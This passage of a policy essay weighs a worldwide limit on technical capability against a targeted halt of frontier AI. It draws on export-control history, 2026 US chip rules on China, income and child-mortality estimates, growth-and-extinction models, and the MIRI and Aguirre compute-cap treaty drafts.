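The effect of export controls on the Soviet Union is hard to measure because the Soviet computer industry had many other problems. The controls probably helped to keep Soviet computing behind, but they did not prevent the Soviet Union from building advanced missiles and submarines. They also cost the countries that imposed them money. A panel of the American National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that export controls cost the United States about $9 billion a year.

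The United States had less success restricting encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a weapon and generally let companies export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student with access to about 120 workstations found one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so no one could have found a 128-bit key this way.

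Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves using published mathematics. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that export restrictions were losing them sales even though the technology was already available abroad, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

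The machine tools CoCom restricted came from a few factories, but anyone with a computer and the right training could write encryption software. Frontier AI's published methods and open-weight models spread the way encryption did, while its chips come from a supply chain even narrower than the one CoCom controlled.

### American chip controls on China since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It has tightened the rules several times since, though not steadily. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chip exports, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, loosened the rules for exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China.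 It had previously refused licences by default, but began deciding case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply the chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with data centres outside China that rent computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main provisions:

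- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.
- The threshold is a total performance score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or a two-thousandth of Colossus 2. Data centres that work together as one system count as one.
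- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The best early evidence of the effect comes from unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They say Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each new model still brought the same improvement, each year Moonshot would fall about six months further behind a competitor that kept its old pace.

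Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could delay the model to early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller model, which it says matches models three or four times the size because of its better design. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also reports that the two kinds of restriction together threaten Chinese developers.

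China came close to the frontier during the first four years of controls, but Moonshot's forecast suggests that Chinese developers had relied heavily on overseas chips, so those years were only a partial test. The new rule is a stricter test, but the licensing deadline for existing data centres has not passed, and companies that want the rule softened have a reason to emphasise the damage.

### How far Chinese chips can replace American ones

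Chinese companies have bought many more domestic chips since the controls began. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had more than half of the home market by July, but Nvidia's chips still led in training frontier models.

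A chipmaker's revenue is a poor measure of the computing power it produces. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million. Many of Huawei's chips still contain foreign parts from a stockpile that will probably run out this year. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

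The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had reached a similar result using generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make. It put Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027. According to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Huawei has since moved up the release of its next chip by three quarters, to early 2027. An earlier release would help but would not close a 25-fold gap.

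A country whose chips lag behind Nvidia's may still be able to train powerful models. The equivalent of 880,000 H100s is more than eight times the capacity of the largest known AI data centre in August 2024. The controls have also given Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, much as American restrictions once encouraged Sweden to build its own computers. The controls on China probably slow it now, but may make it less dependent on American technology in the long run.

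When BIS announced the November rule, it said the United States wants other countries to adopt American technology but wants to keep it from those that threaten US security. The controls were never meant to stop AI, and a government that would accept losses to stay ahead in AI might not accept them to give it up.

### Why a general limit would weaken its own enforcers

The limits on Germany and Iraq and the Cold War embargoes were each enforced by countries whose own economies kept growing. If every country were under the limit, enforcement problems would develop in several steps.

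To enforce limits, someone first has to detect forbidden work. Inspectors need to understand the technology about as well as the people they inspect, and they need laboratories, satellites and intelligence services. All of these depend on educated people and tax revenue, so cutting the inputs to technology would also leave fewer inspectors.

Someone also has to punish violations. Sanctions hurt when the countries imposing them have markets, loans or goods that the target wants. In a poor world with little trade, nobody would have much to withhold. Countries could still use military force, but armies cost money too. Courts would also be weaker, so governments would find it harder to enforce the limit on companies in their own countries.

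A government would then have to decide whether to break the rules. It would probably comply if:

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from breaking the limit

Suppose a government would at first gain 10 by violating the limits and lose 50 if caught. A 20 percent chance of being caught is then enough to deter it. As other countries become poorer, they can impose only smaller penalties, and an advantage over them is worth more because they are less able to defend themselves or catch up. If the loss halves to 25 and the gain doubles to 20, deterrence takes an 80 percent chance. Once the gain exceeds the loss, even certain detection would not be enough. The numbers are invented, but both changes make violations more attractive while inspectors become scarcer.

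A long decline would also slow violations, because a government that wanted frontier AI would first have to train researchers and build chip factories. That would take years and be hard to hide, so even weaker inspectors might notice in time. The danger is greater in the early years, when plenty of chips and experienced engineers remain. Poverty alone would not maintain the limit. West German industrial output passed its 1936 level within five years of the surrender, because the skills had survived and the Allies had stopped restricting industry.

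A country that enforced the limits but was exempt from them would keep its inspectors and armies, but also its ability to build AI. In July 1946, less than three months after Law No. 25 banned applied nuclear physics in Germany, the United States tested two atomic bombs. An enforcer with the world's only working AI laboratories would have no rival to fear and might choose to slow down. But its leaders could also use AI to make their position permanent, and no other country would be strong enough to stop them.

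### Could a few strong states watch one another?

The best reply is that a few strong states, perhaps the United States and China, could enforce the limit together. They would keep their economies, scientists and armies, but would agree not to build frontier AI and to let each other inspect for it. They would also stop other countries from building it. Each would be strong enough to detect cheating and respond, so nobody would have to trust a single enforcer exempt from the limit.

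The Cold War offers some support for the idea that such limits could be enforced. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each country kept inspectors at a missile plant in the other for 13 years. Both sides had good reason to comply, because each could rebuild its missiles if the other cheated. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it. Joint control of Germany after the Second World War was less successful. The four occupying powers had to check whether disarmament was moving at the same pace in every zone, and in March 1948 the Soviet representative walked out of the Control Council for good.

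Mutual inspection would make enforcement more plausible, but it would change the proposal from a worldwide reduction in technical capability to a targeted limit in the two countries that matter most. The United States and China would still have the capital, educated people and laws to build frontier AI. Only their agreement would stop them, and if it failed, both could start again quickly.

It would also leave little reason to impoverish everyone else. Most countries can't build frontier AI now, and those that come closest, such as France and South Korea, need imported chips that the strong states could refuse to supply or allow only under inspection. Limiting the weaker countries' general technical capability would help only if better methods made advanced chips unnecessary. Inspectors would then have far more places to check, and a shortage of trained people could reduce the number of groups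 able to build a dangerous system. But the strong states would have to keep billions of people poor to guard against something they could still do themselves.

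## What would it cost people, and would it lower the risk from AI?

A worldwide loss of technical capability would cause many deaths, mostly among children in poor countries. These deaths would begin long before the loss stopped anyone from training an AI model, since even a recession that delayed AI by a few months would probably cause some. Whether the loss of capability would make AI less dangerous depends on what people did with the extra time and how safe a poorer world would be in other ways.

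### Income and survival

People in richer countries live longer. In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against income per person and found that the curve rose steeply among poor countries and flattened among rich ones. This does not prove that income saves lives, since healthy people can earn more, and a competent government may bring both growth and clean water. Preston attributed 75 to 90 percent of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to causes other than a country's own income, such as vaccines and insecticides. A general limit on technical capability would threaten these as well as income, because they come from the research it would restrict.

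Changes within countries are better evidence. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (1996), in *Wealthier Is Healthier*, looked at income changes whose causes had nothing to do with children's health, such as movements in export prices. They found that a 10 percent rise in income reduces child mortality by about 2 to 4 percent. Sarah Baird, Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady (2011) studied 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries. When income per person fell by 1 percent, 24 to 40 more infants died per 100,000 births.

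*Estimated impact of the 2020 economic downturn on under-5 mortality* (Cardona, Millward and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many deaths of children under 5 a recession would cause in 129 low- and middle-income countries. It used data from 1990 to 2020 to measure how child mortality changes with income in each country, then calculated the effect of a one-year fall in income. About half of the estimated extra deaths were in sub-Saharan Africa.

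Their totals are probably several times too high. They multiplied the death rate by the number of children under five, but that rate is deaths before age five per 1,000 births, so they should have used the number of births in a year, which is much smaller. That would explain why they start from 19.2 million child deaths a year, when the United Nations counted about 5 million in 2020. The percentage increases are more believable, and the last column applies them to the UN figure.

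| Fall in income per person | Extra child deaths, as published | Increase in child deaths | Extra deaths using the UN count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 282,996 | 1.5% | about 74,000 |
| 10% | 585,802 | 3.1% | about 153,000 |
| 15% | 911,026 | 4.7% | about 237,000 |

These increases fit the range that Pritchett and Summers found. If the same relationship held for much larger losses, halving incomes would raise child deaths by about 22 percent, or 1.1 million a year. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate assumes that vaccination and the number of doctors stay the same. The estimate for a 5 percent recession is 42 percent higher without adjustments for these and a few other factors.

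Recessions do not raise death rates everywhere. Ensor, Cooper and colleagues (2010) studied 14 high- and middle-income countries in *The impact of economic recession on maternal and infant mortality*. They found a modest link between economic growth and deaths of mothers and infants from 1936 to 1965, but none in later periods. Christopher Ruhm (2000) found that American death rates fall slightly when unemployment rises, partly because fewer people die in traffic accidents. Rich countries now have hospitals and welfare payments that protect people in a short recession, but a general limit on technical capability would eventually weaken both.

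The pandemic recession of 2020 was a partial test. *Economic shocks predict increases in child wasting prevalence* reports that nearly all low- and middle-income economies shrank sharply that year, and that as many as 140 million people may have fallen into extreme poverty. It links such shocks to wasting, the dangerous weight loss that hunger and infection cause in young children. UN estimates show no jump in child deaths in 2020, but poor countries often learn of deaths only from surveys taken years later. If the recession did kill children, the effect was probably to slow a long decline in child mortality.

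### Who would bear the loss

About 824 million people, or 10.1 percent of the world, lived on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices, in 2024, according to the World Bank (2026). The bank defines this as extreme poverty and projects that the share will fall to 9.8 percent in 2026. In 1950 it was about 60 percent, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. Our World in Data, a research publication, reports that 43 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa are extremely poor this year. Fewer than 2 percent of people in South Asia are extremely poor, but more than 80 percent live on $3 to $10 a day, so a large enough fall in income would return most of them to extreme poverty.

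Slower growth harms people even without a collapse. Another 243 million people would have escaped extreme poverty if the poverty rate had kept falling as fast as it did from 2000 to 2013, according to a World Bank report described in Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026). Growth does not help everyone equally, though. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* finds that world consumption has risen 70 percent since 1990 with little improvement for people in extreme poverty, partly because anyone who gains enough is no longer counted as extremely poor.

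A cut deep enough to threaten the most advanced chip factories would be far worse. Under the rough assumptions used earlier about the chip industry's costs, the world economy might have to shrink to about a twelfth of its size. If all incomes fell in proportion, everyone now living on less than $36 a day would end up below $3 a day, the line for extreme poverty. About 80 percent of the world lives on less than $30 a day, so more than four-fifths of humanity would be in extreme poverty. Average output per person would be around $1,200 a year, slightly less than Uganda's today.

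Food production would also fall. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues (2008) estimated that nitrogen fertiliser from factories feeds nearly half of the world's people. If the world lost the ability to run those factories, it could not feed its present population.

Most of these people have almost nothing to do with frontier AI. Together, the extremely poor consume less than $1 trillion a year, about half a percent of world output, even after adjusting for the lower prices they pay. Cutting incomes in sub-Saharan Africa, which does very little of the world's research, would kill children without noticeably changing what OpenAI or Moonshot could afford. Poor countries supply some engineers who emigrate, but closing schools there would take decades to affect frontier companies.

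Poor countries may become able to build AI later, as China did, which is a reason to watch populous countries that grow quickly. It does not justify keeping Niger or Burundi poor, since neither could pay for a frontier developer even after decades of fast growth. The people with the least influence over AI would probably lose the most, as ordinary Iraqis did under sanctions aimed at their government's weapons.

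### Yudkowsky's argument for slower growth

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked readers online whether slower economic growth might be good news. He said he had grown up believing that growth accounts for much of what makes modern life better than life in the Middle Ages, and that this would still be a good approximation if technology were going to progress steadily. His doubt came from AI. He expected the future to depend on a race between "friendly" AI, with goals compatible with human interests, and AI without such goals. His argument had four steps:

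1. Safety research is more mathematical and depends more on insight. Each result builds on the last, so adding people does not speed it up much.
2. Developers can build dangerous AI out of many separate pieces, so the work divides more easily among many people.
3. Dangerous AI also gains more from raw computing power.
4. Faster growth adds people and computers, so it speeds up dangerous AI more than safety research.

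Suppose building dangerous AI takes 1,000 person-years of work that researchers can divide freely among themselves, while the safety work takes 15 one-year steps that they must do in order. With 50 AI researchers, the dangerous system arrives after 20 years and the safety work is ready in time. If growth doubles the number of researchers, the system arrives after 10 years, but the safety work still takes 15.

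Yudkowsky said he would rather live in a world where dangerous AI was due in 2055 than in 2035. But he was not proposing that people spend money or effort on deliberately slowing the world economy. He expected such efforts to have very small effects and thought many would be risky. He wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid chances to help the economy grow when they came up anyway.

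### The replies from Christiano, Grace and others

Paul Christiano, who later led safety research on language models at OpenAI, replied that the argument held only if five claims were true, including that AI would arrive soon and that safety depended on one theoretical problem. He gave each claim at most an even chance of being true and put the chance that all five were true at under 1 percent. He thought that even if all five were true, a 1 percent change in economic activity would make little difference to how researchers divided their work, and that fewer wars would matter far more.

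Yudkowsky replied that splitting almost any event into enough steps can make it look improbable. He reduced the five claims to about three and gave them odds of at least 5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour, for a combined probability of about 50 percent. Most of the dispute was therefore about the claims themselves, especially whether safety work is harder to divide than other AI work.

Christiano also argued that growth is good because it speeds up things people are trying to do, such as education and better government, more than it speeds up wars, accidents and natural disasters. On this view, a world that grows faster has fewer disasters before it reaches any given level of technology. Yudkowsky replied that it would also have less time to think. He suggested imagining that the previous century's growth had taken ten fewer years, and asking whether people would be better or worse prepared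 for AI.

Katja Grace thought Yudkowsky had the effect of growth on parallel work backwards. If the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. A self-driving car, for example, gives a researcher more hours to think. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done separately, each starting with no experience. In Grace's view, growth is more like giving everyone extra time than like speeding time up, so it should help work that is hard to divide.

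Some replies questioned whether the economy was the right focus. One reader pointed out that a new cold war could slow growth while governments spent heavily on military research. Others expected people in a stagnant economy to cooperate less and take more risks with technology to restore growth. Another noted that growth in the poorest countries adds almost nothing to research, so even someone who accepted Yudkowsky's argument should welcome that growth.

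### What AI since 2013 has shown

Yudkowsky was right that AI would benefit from raw computing power. Even the better methods found since then have mostly helped at large scale. Thousands of people can also share the work on one model.

His picture of safety research has proved less accurate. Much of that research now consists of experiments on existing models. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, which developers later used to make chatbots follow instructions. Other researchers study the calculations inside trained models to find out how they work. Both kinds of research need compute and capable models, and many people can work on them at once. Freezing AI in 2013 would have prevented most of this research.

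But these methods may not be enough for much more capable systems, and a deeper theory might still need years of sequential thought. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, spent much of the following decade looking for such a theory. In 2024 it said this research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and turned mainly to persuading governments to stop AI development.

Economic growth has also had little influence on the pace of AI. If the world economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year since 2013, it would now be about 12 percent smaller. If AI had received the same share of output, the delay formula given earlier implies that it would be only five to ten weeks behind. Slower growth would also have slowed chip development, so the true delay might be longer. But AI companies grew mainly by taking a larger share of the world's money, which they could have done even in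 a stagnant economy.

A general limit on technical capability would slow growth, but it would also remove the educated people who do safety research, so the extra years would be worth less. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that someone is still doing this research.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have since built models of the trade-off between growth and extinction. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumed that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a yearly chance of killing everyone. He asked how long people should keep using it. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, they should stop when:

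value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g ÷ δ

American policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. At a risk of 1 percent a year, g ÷ δ is 10, which is above six, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people become richer, they value a year of life more relative to their consumption, and they stop using AI when a year is worth 10 times average consumption. At a risk of 2 percent, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below six, so they should stop at once.

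How soon they should stop at the 1 percent risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but when γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
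| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Economists usually take γ to be at least 1, so this model does not settle the matter. In a second model, people either accept or refuse a one-time risk. With γ at 2, they should accept up to a 4.9 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth, and only 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. But if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, they should accept up to 29 percent, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

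These results depend on Jones's assumptions that the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year without AI and that refusing AI brings no extinction risk of its own. These assumptions fit a targeted limit on AI much better than a general limit on technology, which would also take away ordinary growth.

Jones also notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. In the model, with γ at 2, an average American should accept an extinction risk of up to about 1.7 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth. An American with half as much to spend should accept up to 4 percent. A general limit on technical capability would therefore make people more tempted to break it, because it would make everyone poorer.

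*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers paying to make AI safer. The United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to fight Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than average yearly output per person. Jones's main estimate is that it would be justified to spend 15.8 percent of output a year for ten years, and in most cases it would be justified to spend at least 1 percent, even if future generations count for nothing. Spending is not justified if the risk is small and the money does little to reduce it.

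These sums are very large, and they support the view that preventing extinction can justify great sacrifice. But Jones assumes that the money buys safety. One percent of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year, which could pay for a lot of research and inspection. Under a general limit, that output would never be produced, so it couldn't pay for any of this work.

### Why standing still could be dangerous

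AI is not the only technology that might end civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examine how the speed of technological development affects the chance of ever suffering an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In their first model, the yearly risk depends on which technologies exist. The chance of surviving is:

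survival = e^(−total risk)

Risk accumulates over the years. If technology stops at a level where the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent within a century and 63 percent within a thousand years, and it approaches certainty over a long enough time. Long-term survival is possible only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, and a world that stops advancing never develops the technology that might reduce it that far.

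The two economists give the example of a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Repeating this enough times would probably end in catastrophe.

In a second model, governments can give up some consumption to reduce risk. Poor people give up little because they need the consumption. As they become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk therefore rises with technology at first and then falls, a pattern the economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar theory about inequality. In one example, the chance of survival is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would lower it by about as much, so a delay of that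 length would be worthwhile if it reliably removed a few percentage points of AI risk.

The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than having it. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time development takes but multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ, so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Speed makes no difference to total risk if ζ is 1, but if ζ is more than 1, going faster is more dangerous unless better safety policy makes up for it. When the danger comes only from development, complete stagnation is the safest choice because nobody develops the next dangerous technology.

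AI risk fits this second description fairly well, because the main fear is that someone will build a system more capable than today's. Nuclear weapons fit the first, because they already exist. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 10 percent from AI, 3.3 percent from engineered pandemics, and 0.1 percent each from nuclear war and climate change. These add up to about 13.5 percent.

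Suppose a general limit removed only the AI risk and left the other risks at a total of about 3.5 percent a century forever, while continued development led to safety after one dangerous century. The limit would then be safer than continued development for about four centuries and more dangerous after that. If it also removed the pandemic risk, it would stay safer for about 7,000 years. Ord's numbers are guesses, and no one knows whether development would lead to safety, but the comparison depends heavily on the risk that remains without AI.

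A reader quoted in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* similarly argues that stopping may be better if risk is low now and would climb very high before falling. In their 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from the opposite case. They find that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

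Others doubt the assumption about governments. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of the model, a commenter relays the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity, though much of the danger comes from countries that cannot agree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise warns that poor coordination could prevent spending on safety from rising. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the earlier model ties risk to consumption when technology is the more likely source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model meets that objection.

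They agree that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion, and that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. For example, speeding up vaccines while holding back tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all technology. An earlier model by Jones (2016) has a similar implication. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth in that model does no harm in itself but uses inventors who could work on safety, so the remedy is to move inventors to safety work rather than to have fewer of them.

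### Would a collapse stop AI or postpone it?

If people eventually rebuilt what they had lost, they would face the same decisions about AI later. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of returning to today's technology at well over 95 percent, even if 99.9 percent of people died, leaving about 8 million. His estimate is a judgement, since no disaster close to that scale has ever happened.

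A general limit that left most people alive would be easier to recover from. An economy cut to a twelfth of its size would take about 125 years to recover at 2 percent growth a year, or about 63 years at 4 percent. Easily mined coal is scarcer than it was in 1800, which might slow a second industrialisation, but people would already know about solar panels and nuclear reactors.

MacAskill has since written about having to go through the dangerous period twice, in work for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He considers a society that survives the arrival of superintelligent AI and then loses a century or more of technology in a war or pandemic. If each passage carries a 10 percent risk and the chance of such a setback after the first is 10 percent, the second passage adds nearly a percentage point to the total risk. One of his examples closely resembles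 a general limit. People ban advanced AI after several scares while the population shrinks, and over centuries they lose the ability to make advanced chips. Later the population recovers and someone develops AI again.

For a decline that comes before advanced AI, the total risk is roughly:

total risk = d + (1 − d) × r × p

Here d is the chance that the decline itself ends in catastrophe, r is the chance of recovery, and p is the risk from AI after recovery. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 percent both now and after recovery, and r is 95 percent. The decline then lowers the total risk from 10 to 9.5 percent if d is zero, but raises it if d is more than about 0.6 percent. Bostrom would also count a permanent failure to recover as a catastrophe, which would add another 5 percentage points. The decline lowers the risk substantially only if people handle AI better the second time.

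A second attempt at advanced AI might be safer if the memory of the first made people careful. MacAskill expects it to be riskier, because he thinks present society is doing unusually well, though by a low standard, and later societies would probably be closer to average. He illustrates this with a 5 percent risk the first time and 20 percent the second. A reader of his draft pointed out that some of the risk may reflect ignorance rather than chance. If controlling advanced AI is either easy or hard, trying again later won't change that, and a delay would help only if people used it to find out which.

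What they could use would depend on what survived:

- **Chips** wear out. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption meant a dead chip, about 9 percent would fail each year, and a tenth would still work after 24 years. A tenth of Colossus 2 would have the computing power of about 150,000 H100s, more than any known AI data centre had in August 2024. Keeping it running would also take a power station, cooling and spare parts.
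- **Models** are easy to copy. Even one as large as Kimi K3 fits on a single hard drive. An unpowered solid-state drive may lose data within a few years, and hard drives eventually fail too, but during a gradual decline people could keep making new copies. After a sudden collapse with no electricity for decades, they would probably lose most of them.
- **Written knowledge** would last longest. The main ideas behind current AI would fit in a short book, according to one of MacAskill's readers. Another expected people to work hard at recovering old research, since whoever understood it first could become rich.
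- **Practical skill** would disappear soonest. MacAskill worries especially about safety research, because so few people do it and much of what they know is unwritten.

A slow decline in technical capability would preserve most of what someone needs to build advanced AI again, while a sudden decline would destroy more of it and kill far more people. In either case, the next developers would know that this kind of AI is possible, which nobody knew for certain in 2013. They might also find working models before they found anyone who understood how to make them safe.

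### Is it right to impose poverty to prevent extinction?

Some philosophers think preventing extinction could justify almost any sacrifice. Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. He argued that the second and third outcomes differ much more than the first and second, because only the third prevents all future generations from existing. If billions of people could live in each of thousands of future centuries, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would save more lives than would be lost in a century of poverty. Someone who accepts this and believes a general limit would work has a serious moral case for it.

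Thorstad challenges part of this reasoning because, if the danger stays high, humanity will probably not last long enough for the distant future to count for much. In his simplest model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one ordinary century of human life. The value becomes enormous only if later centuries are safe, and a poor world with nuclear weapons might never become safe.

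A more ordinary cost-benefit comparison gives a rough limit on how large a loss would be worth accepting. Using Jones's figures for an average American, permanently halving consumption is as bad as a 12 percent chance of extinction if γ is 1, or a 17 percent chance if it is 2. In the surveys that Grace cites, the median researcher estimates the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. On these assumptions, permanently halving incomes would do more harm than good even if it removed that risk completely. Including future generations does not change this, because they would be poor too. If γ is 1, a fall in consumption to a twelfth of its current level is as bad as a 41 percent chance of extinction. Someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is the likely result of continuing AI development, would still accept that loss. So might someone who gives the future great weight and expects the poverty to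 be temporary.

Under other ethical views, the way the limit would work is itself objectionable, because people have rights that others may not violate just to produce a greater total benefit. Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries violate the rights of the poor, rather than merely failing to help them, by imposing economic rules that foreseeably and avoidably keep them in severe poverty. A policy that deliberately made people poor would violate their rights much more clearly. It would kill children who had no part in building AI and whose parents had no vote on the policy.

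Many people who believe in such rights allow exceptions to prevent a large enough disaster, and extinction would kill those same children. But they usually require good evidence that the danger is real, that the harm would prevent it, and that nothing less harmful would work. AI researchers disagree about whether the danger is real. It is also hard to show that a general limit would prevent it, because people could recover and build AI later, or that nothing less harmful would work, because most of the people a general limit would impoverish live in countries that cannot build frontier AI anyway.

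## Could a halt be aimed at frontier AI alone?

If only a few countries can build frontier AI, only a few have to agree to stop, and everyone else can go on working, studying and inventing. The small number of capable countries is the reason behind the proposal to lower technical capability, but it is at least as good a reason for the much narrower policy of halting frontier AI alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without restraining other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments could therefore halt frontier AI at first, but they would soon have to restrain others.

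Most people would notice little if a halt applied only to frontier AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a ban could leave today's chatbots, self-driving cars and medical AI in use. AI companies and their investors would lose a great deal, but all spending on AI chips and data centres comes to just under 1 percent of world output, and the money and engineers could move to other work. A general limit on technical capability, by contrast, might have to shrink the whole economy to a twelfth of its size.

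A sudden end to AI investment could still cause a recession. If incomes in poor countries fell by 1 percent for a year, the estimates given earlier imply about 15,000 extra child deaths.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Campaigners have drafted treaties of this kind since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and three colleagues at MIRI wrote the most detailed draft. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

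The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Below 10^22 operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10^24, the draft bans training.

This ceiling is far below the frontier. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the limit. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train new ones like them.

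The draft also requires owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to move them into monitored facilities. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps half that in practice. At the practical rate, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24, so a cluster too small to require monitoring could hardly complete a forbidden run.

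In MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the United States and China would form an executive council that decides unanimously. A technical body under it would track chips, inspect data centres and pause any training run it found worrying. The two countries would also use their own intelligence services to check each other. Other countries would join later. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, cyberattacks and military strikes. Members would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving.

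Scher and colleagues kept the training limits from 2025 unchanged in the 2026 conference version. The notes to an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describe the numbers as best guesses, so the limits are not precise estimates of danger.

### Aguirre's compute caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a looser limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. No developer had used that much when he wrote, but Colossus 2 could now do it in about two weeks. To keep AI from working too fast for people to control, he would also limit a model's speed to 10^20 operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed.

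Each government would enforce the caps on its own territory, and an international agreement would assure governments that their rivals were doing the same. Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China would have to take part. Much of the checking would depend on security features inside the chips, similar to those that let Apple lock a stolen phone:

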